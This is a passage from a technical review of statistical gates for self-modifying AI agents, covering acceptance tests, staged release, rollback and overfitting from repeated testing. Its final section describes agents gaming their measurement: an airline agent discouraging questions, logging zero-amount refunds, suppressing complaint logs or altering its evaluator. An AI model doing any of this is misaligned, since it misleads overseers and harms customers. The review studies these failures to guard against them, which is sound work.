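A stricter approach is to require statistical evidence. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) first examines a gate that accepts any edit that raises the average score. Depending on the model and benchmark, the edits it accepted broke between 2.4% and 45.6% of the tasks that the agent could already solve. The paper replaces this gate with one that, like McNemar's test, counts the tasks that only the candidate solves, *w*, and those that only the incumbent solves, *l*. The new gate accepts an edit if *w − λl* is positive, the result is statistically significant, and the edit breaks no more than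 a set share of solved tasks. Here *λ* is the number of newly solved tasks needed to offset one lost task.

With *λ* = 1, eight repairs and no losses would occur by luck only 0.4% of the time, so the gate accepts the change. A result at least as good as five repairs and three losses would occur by luck 36% of the time, so the gate rejects it. By this standard, Tayebati and colleagues' replays are far too few. Even if a rule repaired all three failed cases and broke nothing, that result would occur by luck 12.5% of the time.

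Wang and colleagues' gate produced the highest final score in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, beating the gate that used the average score by a mean of 8.7 points. Comparing the versions task by task accounted for 6.2 of those points, and the significance test added the other 2.5. The test controls the error rate for only one comparison, but the gate reuses the same tasks for every candidate.

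### When replay is impossible

Some tasks are too difficult to replay. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Tayebati and colleagues would have had to rebuild the whole environment for each candidate rule. In such cases, their software applies the rule and monitors the next three sessions. It keeps the rule if the original failure does not return, or if the failure rate is at least 0.05 below its earlier level. If there is no earlier record, the software sets the earlier rate to 1, meaning a failure in every session.

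That assumption makes the test very easy to pass, because a useless rule then fails only if the problem occurs in all three sessions. If the problem occurs in half of all sessions anyway, a useless rule passes with probability

*1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%.*

On Terminal-Bench, the gate accepted all 70 rules that the agents proposed. An accurate measure of how often the failure occurred before the change would help, but it wouldn't be enough. If the failure normally occurs in 20% of sessions, there is a 51% chance that it won't occur in three sessions in a row, even if nothing has improved. The test also includes no protected cases, so it can't detect whether a rule causes damage elsewhere.

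It is unclear how many rules the gate accepted on this weaker evidence. Tayebati and colleagues say these later sessions settled every case that replay did not, which would be 1,503 of the 2,306 decisions. But outside Terminal-Bench they recorded only 439 such trials, too few for the 1,433 rules that would have needed them. Some replays were also poor evidence, because a mistake about units stopped many replays in the airline tasks before the agent reached the behaviour in question.

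### Whether repairing one failure helps with others

The first condition makes sense only if fixing the original failure is a sign of a better agent. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* tests this with data from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own source code, and with two controlled experiments.

The study relies on the fact that the Darwin Gödel Machine often picks one of an agent's failed tasks at random and uses it to propose a change. If the choice of task makes no difference, the change should repair that task about as often as it repairs the agent's other failed tasks. To separate the possible effects, it is enough to record whether each change repaired the chosen task, what share of the other failed tasks it repaired, and how many correct answers it made wrong.

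Across 145 changes, the agents repaired 8.3% of the failures that had prompted the changes and 11.6% of their other failures, a difference of −3.3 percentage points (95% interval −8.2 to +2.0). If the true repair rate were eight points higher for the failures that prompted the changes, the difference would probably have shown up. In the main run on software problems, a typical change repaired about seven tasks out of 58 and broke about six.

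So the agent's progress may have come mainly from selection. In a simulation, some changes helped and others harmed, with no effect on average. After selection by the system's own rules, the best agent had a median score of 0.51, close to the real run's 0.50. Selection could therefore have been enough, though the feedback may also have contributed.

The controlled experiments show that feedback can direct a revision toward a particular failure. In the first, a small model, Qwen3-4B, revised its own instructions after seeing a failed question and the correct answer. When the original instructions were sound, 14 of 27 revisions (52%) repaired the question shown, compared with a repair rate of 27% for other failed questions. But accuracy fell by 19 points on average. The revisions repaired about 10 answers and broke about 44, and only four of the 27 scored higher than the original.

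At least ten of the 14 revisions that repaired their target therefore failed to improve the overall score. A gate with only the first condition would have accepted them. More than half of the broken answers were wrong in form, often because the model had rewritten the line that controlled the length and format of its answers. Revisions did better when the researcher had planted errors in the instructions. Accuracy then rose by 5.4 points on average, and 21 of 28 revisions scored higher than the original.

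The second experiment kept the answer format outside the editable text and scored revisions on new questions. Showing Qwen the target failure, instead of another from the same category, made a repair 20 percentage points more likely. For Phi-4-mini, the 7-point difference was not statistically significant. Qwen's revisions now broke only 5–7% of correct answers, but other differences between the two experiments may have contributed to that drop.

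The study also tested a simple gate that allowed up to three attempts and kept the first whose score on separate questions did not fall. Such a gate can reject bad changes, but any improvement has to be among the changes the system proposes. For Phi, the gate reduced the share of correct answers that full rewrites turned wrong from 14.0% to 9.6%, without a clear gain in overall accuracy. When Qwen made eight revisions in a row and the gate kept only those that did not lower the score, accuracy on new questions rose by 13 to 15 points if the starting instructions contained a planted error, but by less than one point if they were sound.

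### Benefits, costs and a missing comparison

Tayebati and colleagues compared agents with and without their software in 16 pairs of runs, covering four models and four sets of tasks. Average task scores were higher with the software in all 16 pairs. The clearest result was for GPT-5.6-Terra on 166 AppWorld tasks, where the score rose from 0.701 to 0.723 (95% interval for the gain, 0.006 to 0.040). The only other gain whose interval excluded zero was for Claude Sonnet 5 on customer service for a shop.

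If the software had no effect and the pairs were independent, two or more such positive results would occur about 6% of the time. Every difference was positive, which is more impressive, but the pairs share tasks and a single random seed, so they are not 16 independent confirmations. The researchers also measured performance while the agents were still writing rules, rather than freezing the final rules and testing them on new tasks.

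Total spending was $304 with the software and $177 without it, or 1.72 times as high. About $93 of the $304 paid for writing repairs. Tayebati and colleagues put the increase in running time at 1.7 to 7 times, although their times for individual runs imply a range from 2.0 to almost 9. Most of the delay comes from the agent waiting for its scores after every turn. That is probably acceptable for an overnight job, but it might not be when a customer is waiting for a reply.

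The experiment also doesn't show how much the gate contributed, because agents with the software received warnings, extra chances to correct themselves and new rules, which the ordinary agents lacked. The researchers planned a comparison in which every rule would take effect immediately and the later check of the whole rule set would stay the same, but they did not run it. They could not replace that comparison by adding the 211 rejected rules to the existing results, because keeping one bad rule changes which failures the agent meets next and which rules it writes.

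*When Self-Evolution Backfires* (Shang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest available comparison. It compares two versions of an agent that wrote skills after each of five rounds of 50 command-line tasks. The first version kept every skill. The second accepted a skill only if it had the right format, did not lower the success rate on 14 separate tasks, and passed a model's check for false or contradictory advice. The second version then tested which of the remaining skills worked well together.

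| Round | Keeps every skill: success rate (skills) | Uses the gate: success rate (skills) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% (35) | 52% (5) |
| 2 | 60% (68) | 58% (15) |
| 3 | 62% (105) | 62% (25) |
| 4 | 52% (141) | 68% (30) |
| 5 | 50% (179) | 72% (37) |

With 50 tasks, each percentage has an uncertainty interval about 30 points wide, and the agent had learned from these same tasks. On 200 short tasks from another benchmark, the agent scored 69.0% with the gate and 65.5% without it, a much smaller difference. An agent with three handwritten skills scored 57.5%, well below both.

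The gate could help partly by leaving fewer skills to read, but choosing the right skills seems to have mattered as well. When Shang and colleagues removed only the test on separate tasks, success fell from 72% to 62%, although the number of skills rose only from 37 to 45.

Moll and colleagues found that agents that wrote skills did no better than agents with no skills unless a gate tested each candidate skill before keeping it. With the gate, one model's success on medical-record tasks rose from 40.6% to 88.8%, but GPT-4.1 did not improve on a second version of the benchmark. The same gate helped five other self-improvement methods on familiar kinds of task, but none on unfamiliar kinds. Testing the candidates raised the number of model calls during training to about 3.7 times that of the simplest methods. After training, the agent had only about five skills to read, so each task took less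 compute than with the much longer notes that some other methods produced.

A gate can also reject too much. In *Trace2Policy* (2026), an agent learned rules for handling waybills (shipping documents). Its gate didn't affect how often the agent chose the right action, and it lowered accuracy in choosing the right category by about five points. The developers turned the gate off for deployment. They still needed some form of testing, because they had lost 9 to 11 points from an earlier redesign that they adopted without measuring its effect.

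### Approved rules that accumulate

Even if every rule passes the gate, the whole set can make the agent worse. This may have happened to GPT-5.6-Luna on AppWorld in Tayebati and colleagues' experiment. The table shows its advantage over the ordinary agent in each quarter of the run.

| Quarter of the run | Advantage in average task score | Average number of active rules |
|---|---|---|
| First | +0.017 | 13 |
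| Second | +0.009 | Not reported |
| Third | +0.006 | Not reported |
| Fourth | −0.016 | 70 |

Over the same period, the text the agent had to process per turn rose from 1.5 to 2.5 times the ordinary agent's. The rules may have competed for its attention or conflicted with one another. The data can't separate these explanations, and the decline itself is uncertain. Its p-value is 0.022, but with five configurations examined, at least one would show a trend this strong by chance about 10% of the time. GPT-5.6-Terra kept a positive advantage on the same tasks while its rules increased from 10 to 47.

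The software had a second check for this problem. It replayed all saved cases with the full set of active rules and raised an alarm if any case had lost 0.05 or more on any metric. Tayebati and colleagues give three reasons why it would have missed this decline. The saved cases came only from sessions with confirmed failures, whereas the decline appeared across all tasks. The loss was also spread out, so the average could fall by 0.03 without any single case falling by 0.05. Finally, if the agent was opening the wrong rules among so many files, replaying an old case might not reproduce that mistake. The 0.05 margin can also let small losses through repeatedly.

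*What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a critical review, describes a more extreme case in which expanding sets of helpful skills to 202 skills lowered the pass rate by 21 points. The review explicitly presents this as one case, not an estimate of what usually happens.

Testing rules together can catch some of these conflicts. Shang and colleagues' gate starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the skill that most raises the joint success rate, until no remaining skill raises it. Without this step, the agent ended with 58 skills instead of 37, and its success rate fell from 72% to 64%. Moll and colleagues instead limit the number of skills, so an agent with a full library must remove one before adding another.

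An operator can also detect the problem by comparing the agent with one that has none of the learned rules. Tayebati and colleagues discovered the decline by running the agent without rules on all the same tasks in the same order. In live use, an operator could instead give that agent a random share of the tasks. If it starts to do better than the agent with rules, the operator knows that the rule set has become harmful, even if no individual rule is obviously at fault.

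### Staged release

Offline tests can miss requests that nobody recorded, so companies often release a change in stages. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes four stages. Operators first freeze the candidate so that nobody can alter it during the tests. If it passes them, it runs with limited traffic or permissions. It becomes the permanent version only if it also meets criteria the operators set beforehand. They also need to decide in advance which result will stop the trial and who has the authority to do so.

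*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) starts new versions on 1–5% of traffic. In *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026), a conversational assistant first answered recorded requests without showing users the results, then served a small share of live traffic, and later expanded by region and language. Its developers log each component separately, so they can roll back a faulty component without undoing the rest.

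Starting small limits the damage, but it also slows detection. In the earlier example of a success rate that falls from 80% to 76%, operators who already have plentiful data on the incumbent still need about 700 tasks from the candidate for an 80% chance of noticing the loss. If the service handles 10,000 tasks a day and the candidate receives 1% of them, this takes a week and causes about 28 extra failures. A full release would cause about 400 extra failures every day.

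*AGENTREL05-BP02 Facilitate reliable adaptation through evaluation-driven improvement cycles*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, advises companies to test changes offline and release them gradually. It warns against agents that modify themselves while serving users, because noisy feedback can produce a bad update that reaches every running copy. Tayebati and colleagues' software, however, lets a new rule affect live work before the gate approves it. Limiting such a rule to a few sessions would reduce that risk, but the gate would collect evidence more slowly.

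Live trials are also unsuitable for some agents. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* suggests that an agent that only summarises documents can safely receive a share of real traffic. For an agent that can alter records, it recommends running the candidate alongside the incumbent without carrying out the candidate's actions, or having a person approve each action first.

### What a rollback cannot restore

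If a trial goes badly, the operators restore the incumbent. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes restoring the agent's own state from restoring the state of the world. Software can always return the agent's context to an earlier point, because the context is data. Whether an action can be reversed depends on the action. For example, cancelling a seat on a flight leaves something to undo, but looking up the flight does not.

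*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories over long periods, notes that payments, messages and deletions often cannot be undone. The alternative is a compensating action, such as a refund for a wrong charge. To make this possible, the agent should record which rule or memory led to each outside action. If a rule later proves faulty, the operators can find the customers it affected. The survey found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined offered any rollback mechanism.

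Deleting a harmful skill may not undo all of its effects. Shang and colleagues removed eight harmful skills from their ungated agent after its success rate had fallen from 62.3% to 50.0%. This recovered only 1.7 of the 12.3 percentage points lost. When they also removed every skill the agent had written while those eight were in its context, they recovered 6.7 points in total. In one example, a skill for resolving conflicts in the version-control program Git had influenced two later skills, and the agent kept failing related tasks after the first skill was removed.

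Shang and colleagues conclude that such damage is irreversible, but this is true only if the operator deletes skills one by one. Anyone who had saved the whole library from round three could restore it, as with Wang and Qi's prompts. The agent would lose the useful skills from later rounds, but also the harmful ones and everything derived from them. Operators should therefore save complete versions regularly, since they may not discover a bad rule until the agent has built on it.

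### Keeping worse candidates for exploration

A strict gate can prevent improvements that take two steps. Suppose an agent replaces its file editor with a better one but still has instructions written for the old editor. Its score stays lower until a second change updates the instructions. If the gate rejects the first change, the agent may never try the second.

Some systems therefore keep weaker versions as possible starting points. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of them, and its best score in the main run was 0.50. The failure-feedback study reports a highest score of 0.233 for a run without the archive. This comparison is weak evidence about strict gates, though, because the run without an archive had no gate. Every new version that worked replaced the previous one, even if it scored lower.

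A company can explore by keeping the weaker versions in a test environment, where the system can build on them without customers having to use them. The two-condition gate still protects the version in use. Before release, the company should test the best descendant on cases that were not used to select it, because among many candidates some will score well by luck.

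## What repeated testing against the same measurement does to its verdicts

A gate that tests a single candidate can keep the risk of a false acceptance low. But self-modifying agents often test dozens or hundreds of candidates on the same tasks, and some will then pass by luck, even if nobody tries to manipulate the measurement.

### The best of many candidates

Suppose an agent passes half of all tasks and writes 20 candidates, none of which makes any difference. Each candidate attempts 100 tasks. The standard error of its score is

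*√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05,*

or five percentage points. The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The best candidate should therefore score about 59%, which looks like a gain of nine points although the true effect is zero.

With 100 useless candidates, the apparent gain would be about 12.5 points, and with 1,000 it would be about 16. Significance tests have the same problem, because each useless candidate is another chance to accept one by mistake.

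How much of a measured gain to believe depends on how good the agent's proposals usually are. Suppose their true effects follow a normal distribution with mean *m* and variance τ², and the measurement adds random error with variance σ². If the measured gain is *d*, then

*expected true gain = m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (d − m).*

In the example, σ is five points. If true effects typically vary by two points around zero, the fraction is 4/29, and a measured gain of nine points implies an expected true gain of only 1.2 points. If the average proposal instead makes the system two points worse, the same measured gain implies an expected loss of half a point. The formula holds for the best of 20 candidates as well as for a single one, as long as *m*, τ and σ are right. An operator can estimate *m* and τ by retesting a random sample of old candidates on new tasks, including those the gate rejected.

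### What each verdict gives away

The discussion so far has covered an agent that writes all its candidates before seeing any scores. Usually the agent sees each verdict before it writes the next candidate, so information about the test tasks gets into the candidates themselves.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how much participants in a machine-learning competition can learn about the hidden answers from their scores alone. Participants submit lists of predicted labels, and a leaderboard shows how many are correct. A participant submits many lists of random guesses, discards those that scored below 50%, and takes a majority vote among the rest for each label. Each remaining list agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 1,000 lists and 4,000 hidden labels, the combined list should score about 61% on those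 labels but still 50% on any others.

That participant exploits the leaderboard on purpose, but an agent that merges every edit with an above-average score follows almost the same procedure by accident.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured the damage from repeated testing in agents that revised their own prompts for school maths and science questions. The agents used small, old models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. A greedy gate accepted any prompt that scored higher than the current one on a small set of questions (40 in the main experiment), which it reused every round. When no real improvement was available, the gate still accepted 13 to 21 changes per run. On separate questions, 72% to 100% of those changes brought no gain or did harm, and the weakest agent lost 4.9 points. Better models would propose better prompts, but scores on 40 questions would be just as noisy.

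One way to bound the leak is to count the sequences of verdicts the agent could have seen. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) points out that *k* yes-or-no verdicts can form at most 2ᵏ different sequences, so a given agent could write at most 2ᵏ different candidates next. If a test misjudges each candidate fixed in advance with probability β, it misjudges the one the agent actually writes with probability at most 2ᵏβ.

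To estimate roughly how many tasks a reusable test set needs, suppose an operator wants 95% confidence that no candidate's score is more than five points too high.

| Use of the test set | Tasks that are enough |
|---|---|
| One candidate, chosen beforehand | 600 |
| 100 candidates in a row, each written after seeing all earlier verdicts | 14,500 |
| The same, but testing stops after the fifth acceptance | 4,200 |

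The third figure is much lower than the second because most verdicts must then be rejections, which leaves far fewer possible sequences. These are worst-case figures from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, and they hold only if the agent learns nothing except the verdicts. Park and Choi's agents did almost as well with accept-or-reject verdicts alone as with full numbers, so hiding the scores may reduce performance only slightly.

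### Test sets designed for reuse

Dwork and colleagues developed two methods for reusing a holdout, a set of data reserved for testing. One of them, SparseValidate, answers yes-or-no questions and relies on one of the two answers being rare, as in the third row above.

Their other method, Thresholdout, compares a candidate's average score on the holdout with its average on the training data, which the analyst may study freely. For an agent, the training data would be the tasks it examines when it writes a change. If the two averages are close, Thresholdout only confirms this; otherwise, it returns the holdout average with random noise added. A candidate that does as well on the holdout as on the training tasks reveals almost nothing about the holdout, so only candidates that overfit use it up. The number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the number of independent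 holdout examples, *n*, provided that the number of overfitted candidates grows no faster than *n²*.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder, a simpler method, stores the best score so far and reports a new one only if a submission beats the old one by more than a fixed margin. Suppose the best score is 60% and the margin is two points. A participant who scores 61.5% sees 60% again. One who scores 62.4% sees 62%, because the Ladder also rounds the scores it reports. Since no score can exceed 100%, a two-point margin allows only about 50 new best scores, however many submissions participants make.

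With *k* submissions and *n* test examples, the Ladder limits the error in the best announced score to at most the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3). On an ordinary leaderboard, the error can grow in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), which increases much faster with *k*. The Ladder achieves its smaller error by guaranteeing the accuracy of only the best score so far, not of every submission's score. Earlier theoretical work had shown that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can accurately answer many more than *n²* questions if each may depend on the earlier answers.

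The guarantee is also very conservative. With a five-point margin and 100 submissions, the formula requires about 40,000 examples to keep the error within ten points with 95% confidence. A practical version sets the margin from the standard error of the difference between two submissions. It resisted the majority-vote attack, and on 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating competition it produced nearly the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard. That competition had little overfitting, so the result mainly shows that the Ladder does no harm. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who only check whether their latest attempt clearly beats their best one are already using something like the Ladder.

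A participant with several accounts can weaken the Ladder's protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of examples the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Parallel copies of an agent would cause the same problem if each had its own record of the best score, so their operator should keep one shared record.

### Small permitted losses

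Some gates accept a candidate that may be slightly worse than the incumbent, because proving a strict improvement takes a lot of data, and a change may be worth having if it makes the agent cheaper without much effect on quality. But the permitted loss applies again at every step. With a margin of one point, 20 successive changes can lower performance by 20 points even though each one meets the rule.

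This problem arose in medicine before it arose with self-modifying agents. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* describes a US Food and Drug Administration proposal under which makers of medical software that keeps learning would submit a protocol for future changes when they first apply for approval. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) studied rules for approving such changes in *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device*. According to a summary by Wu and colleagues, the paper examines how a series of changes, each judged "not much worse" than an approved model, can add up to a serious decline, called bio-creep. One of the paper's guarantees limits the probability of ever approving a bad change. However, a rule of this kind uses up its allowance for error as it runs, which makes it harder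 for good changes to pass.

As with regression detectors, a second baseline can stop the decline. For example, the gate could allow a loss of one point against the incumbent but no more than two points against the original version.

### The Statistical Gödel Machine

The Statistical Gödel Machine permits no loss. It replaces the proof in Schmidhuber's design with a statistical test, and it limits the chance of even one false acceptance in the whole run. Wu and colleagues first published it in October 2025 and have since revised it substantially.

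1. The agent proposes candidates and may screen them on development data as often as it likes.
2. The software freezes the chosen candidate, the incumbent, the scoring rule and the test.
3. It reserves part of a fixed error budget for this attempt before anyone sees the results.
4. It runs both versions on freshly sampled tasks and accepts the candidate only if the test finds an improvement.
5. It records the attempt, including any failure or interruption, so that a restart cannot reset the count.

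Retesting a winner on fresh tasks removes any advantage it gained by luck. The best of the 20 useless candidates would then score 50% on average.

The error budget deals with luck in the confirmation tests themselves. Let δ be the total budget, say 5%, and let α*ₖ* be the part reserved for attempt *k*. One possible schedule is

*αₖ = 0.05 / [k(k + 1)].*

If the *k*th attempt is allowed a 5%/[*k*(*k* + 1)] chance of error, the first attempt gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. Since 1/[*k*(*k* + 1)] equals 1/*k* − 1/(*k* + 1), neighbouring terms cancel in the sum, and the total never exceeds 5%.

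The theorem states that the probability of ever making a false acceptance is at most δ. The proof is short. Let *Hₖ* be the event that candidate *k* is no better than the incumbent, and *Aₖ* the event that the gate accepts it. Whatever happened earlier, a valid test accepts such a candidate with probability at most α*ₖ*. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so

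*P(any false acceptance) ≤ Σ P(Hₖ and Aₖ) ≤ E[Σ αₖ] ≤ δ.*

The theorem doesn't require the attempts to be independent, which matters because each candidate depends on the results of earlier ones. If the objective stays the same, then in at least 95% of runs true performance never falls, though it isn't guaranteed to rise.

Wu and colleagues compare the candidate with the incumbent using a method that resembles betting. The gate starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on the candidate at each task. If it bets half its wealth each time, the wealth is multiplied by 1.5 when only the candidate passes, halves when only the incumbent passes, and otherwise stays the same. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the game is fair at best, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α (Ville's inequality). The gate can therefore check after every task and stop as soon as the wealth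 reaches 1/α.

At the first attempt, the wealth must reach 40, which takes ten wins in a row. At the tenth attempt, it must reach 2,200, which takes 19 wins in a row. Each loss cancels about 1.7 wins.

ZayxShawn's gate, also called PACE, uses the same bet but allows a 5% chance of error for each candidate, with no limit on the chance of error over the whole run. It accepted almost nothing in the runs with no real improvement to find. However, a candidate needs at least eight wins to reach the required wealth of 20. On 40 questions, that means a measured gain of at least 20 percentage points, so the gate would also have rejected most modest improvements.

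### What the simulations found

Wu and colleagues tested their method on a problem small enough to know every true effect. A program estimated the integrals of 36 functions, and each candidate changed how finely the program divided the range. Performance was the share of integrals it estimated accurately enough. They simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds for each rule.

| Rule | Runs with a false acceptance | Final performance | Paired observations per run |
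|---|---|---|---|
| Screening on eight pairs | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Screening, then a fresh test with a 5% error rate | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Screening, then the Statistical Gödel Machine | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |

With screening alone, every run with a false acceptance accepted at least one harmful change. Fresh confirmation prevented this, but an ordinary 5% test worked as well as the shrinking error budget and used slightly fewer resources. When Wu and colleagues required greater accuracy from the program, screening alone made no false acceptances, so confirmation only increased the resources used.

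In a second set of simulations, candidates could be helpful, useless or harmful. The Statistical Gödel Machine made a false acceptance in 0.15–0.20% of runs, compared with 3.35–3.95% for a fresh 5% test. Almost all of this difference came from useless changes, and harmful acceptances were extremely rare under both rules. The stricter rule also missed more improvements. In the setting with the smallest gains, it accepted 0.32 useful changes per run instead of 1.3, and the total improvement was about a quarter as large. This was partly because the bet was too large for such small gains, so even a helpful candidate would typically lose wealth.

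Wu and colleagues also ran the procedure on a real image classifier, though for only two attempts. The first candidate gained 11.7 points on the development data and 11.9 on 25,000 confirmation pairs, and the gate accepted it. The second gained 0.4 points on the development data but showed no gain in the confirmation test, so the gate kept the incumbent.

These results support fresh confirmation much more strongly than they support a budget for the whole run. The budget makes sense where a single bad change would be very harmful. Otherwise, it may be better to use a fresh test with a fixed error rate, plus an occasional check against an old version to catch useless changes that accumulate.

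### What confirmation costs

For a true gain of μ, a confirmation test based on Hoeffding's inequality accepts the candidate with probability 1 − β if the number of paired observations is greater than

*n = (2/μ²) × [√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/β)]².*

The table gives this number for a five-point gain and an 80% chance of acceptance. The last column gives a rough figure for a test like McNemar's, assuming the two versions get different results on 20% of tasks.

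| Attempt | Allowed error | Pairs, Hoeffding test | Pairs, McNemar-type test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | 8,100 | 620 |
| 10th | 0.045% | 13,100 | 1,370 |
| 100th | 0.0005% | 18,200 | 2,200 |

The Hoeffding test needs many pairs because it allows for the possibility that the two versions differ on every task. That many pairs is enough to guarantee the result, but a better test can need far fewer. The size of the gain affects the number of pairs needed more than the number of attempts does. Under the Hoeffding test, the hundredth attempt needs a little over twice as many pairs as the first, while confirming a gain half as large needs four times as many.

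Experiments with self-modifying agents often use far less data than this. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) describes one with a validation set of eight software problems. If a candidate solved all eight and the incumbent solved none, the probability of that result by chance would be 1 in 256. That would fall within the budget above for the first three attempts but not for the fourth.

A gate can use more lenient tests if it limits the share of accepted changes that are bad, instead of the chance of accepting any bad change. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) propose such a gate, called TRUST, in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*. TRUST divides its error budget among the rounds but becomes more lenient as it accepts more changes. After four acceptances, the next test can have up to five times the error allowance it would otherwise get, because one bad change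 would be a smaller share of the total. A language model can give promising candidates more of the budget without weakening the guarantee, because it sets the allowance before it sees any results from the new test.

Gao and colleagues compared gates on question-answering and programming tasks. On average, 45.59% of the changes a greedy gate accepted made the agent no better or worse, compared with 2.78% for TRUST. TRUST had the largest average gain in final performance, 24.8 points. But under its guarantee, a change is bad only if it lowers performance by at least a chosen margin, so small losses could still accumulate. TRUST also reuses one pool of tasks and corrects for the resulting bias. The operator must choose the size of the correction, and the guarantee fails if it is too small.

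### When the gate stops accepting changes

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; earlier titled *Safe Harness*) studies why a careful gate may stop accepting changes. Its main rule sets a minimum for the gain on tasks the agent used to fail and a maximum for the average change on tasks it used to pass. The rule treats all of the change on the second group as loss, the worst case.

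Suppose the agent fails 20% of tasks and the rule permits an average change of five points on the rest. That change could lower the overall score by 0.8 × 5, or four points, so the repairs must add more than four points plus an allowance for measurement error. If these conditions hold at every step, the guaranteed gains add up over the run with high probability.

This rule has a performance ceiling above which it cannot approve any improvement. An agent that fails 4% of tasks can gain at most four points, but the rule would require a gain of more than 0.96 × 5, or 4.8, so no candidate could pass. Cai and colleagues therefore offer a second rule that measures each candidate's actual losses instead of assuming the maximum. It can approve improvements above the ceiling, but it still requires more testing as the agent approaches perfection. In the worst case, halving the remaining room for improvement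 at least doubles the lower bound on the expected number of test runs.

A gate can also stop accepting changes long before the agent reaches any ceiling. Cai and colleagues generated 288 candidates for a data-science programming benchmark and tested them on 48 tasks in each of four settings. Only two passed. On separate tasks, between 26% and 39% of the candidates appeared to meet the target, depending on how the agent had generated them, with large uncertainty. The gate rejected one candidate whose repairs contributed an estimated 14.6 points because the lower confidence bound was 3.8, below the required 5. Additional runs then supported an overall improvement of at least 5.6 points on the separate tasks.

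So the agent had produced at least one good change that there was too little evidence for the gate to accept. However, the share of candidates that met the target overstates the share that were good. The target allowed an average change of 50 points on tasks the agent used to pass, so meeting it did not guarantee an improvement unless the agent failed more than 90% of tasks.

The Statistical Gödel Machine has a related limit. Wu and colleagues prove that its gate will accept only finitely many changes, even in an endless run, if the error allowances add up to a finite total and the evidence available at each attempt has a fixed limit. Their bound on the number of accepted changes is far too large to predict when a real system would stop accepting them.

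### A fixed objective, fixed tasks and a protected evaluator

All of these guarantees depend on conditions that may not hold for an agent in use. The Statistical Gödel Machine's guarantee requires the objective to stay the same. If an airline first rewards its agent for short calls and later for solved problems, a change that passed under the first rule may make the agent worse under the second. In Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines*, the machine could change its own objective if it proved that the new one was better by the standards of the old. Wu and colleagues' test cannot justify such a change. Starting a new error budget after each change of objective doesn't preserve the original guarantee, since five budgets of 5% together allow up to a 25% chance of at least one false acceptance.

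The confirmation tasks must also represent the work the agent will do. Wu and colleagues permit repeated sampling from a fixed pool, even if earlier tests used some of the same tasks, as long as the software draws a new random sample after freezing the candidate. But the guarantee then covers only performance on that pool. An agent could pass every test without cheating while adapting to the pool's peculiarities, so a small pool brings back the overfitting that fresh data was meant to prevent.

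A change can even alter the tasks that follow. If an airline's agent becomes better at refunds, for example, more customers may use it for refunds. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, addresses this with an architecture called SEA. Its gate uses the Statistical Gödel Machine's method of spending an error budget but accepts a candidate if

*lower bound on the gain − ε × W ≥ −tolerance.*

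*W* measures how far apart the two versions' scores are, and ε is an estimate of how strongly a change affects the tasks that follow. Nobody can measure ε directly from the data, and Sengupta says the combined method has not been proved safe. Small losses within the tolerance can also add up. In live tests on 52 software problems, SEA solved four more with one model and five more with another, but those runs left out this gate because it took too long, so they are not evidence that the gate works.

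Cai and colleagues have a proof for changing tasks, but its guarantee is weaker because it subtracts the total shift in the mix of tasks from the guaranteed gain. The guarantee can therefore shrink to nothing if the tasks change a lot. SEA's correction might keep working in that case, but it has not been proven to.

Finally, the candidate must not be able to alter the evaluator, the confirmation data or the record of the remaining error budget. Wu and colleagues put all three in a layer that the agent cannot rewrite. Their theorem assumes that this layer works. If a candidate has changed the evaluator, collecting more fresh observations cannot correct the problem.

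## How the measurement comes to be gamed

A useless candidate that passes a test by luck will usually fail a second test on new tasks, but a candidate that games the measurement will usually pass both. In the earlier equation for the measured difference, luck is part of the random error *E*. Gaming adds to the systematic error *B*, which more tasks do not reduce.

An airline's customer-service agent could game its measurement by three routes:

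- The proxy departs from the aim. The airline scores the agent by how quickly conversations end, and a new version ends them sooner by discouraging questions.
- The test has a flaw. A test of refunds checks only that the database contains a refund entry, and a new version creates entries with an amount of zero.
- The system alters the recording. The agent's own code writes the log of complaints, and a new version stops writing some of them.

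Keeping the agent away from the measuring process prevents only the altered log, because the other two versions never touch that process.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trying to earn a numerical reward, call this problem reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give it a formal definition. Let *P* be a version's average score on the proxy and *U* its real performance. The proxy is hackable if there are any two possible versions, *s* and *c*, for which

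*P(c) > P(s)* and *U(c) < U(s)*.

If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable. Apart from random error, a gate that accepts only changes that raise the proxy score could then never accept one that makes the system worse, though it could accept one that makes no difference.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values having each room clean but gives the robot a simplified reward.

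| True value (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy reward | Hackable? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
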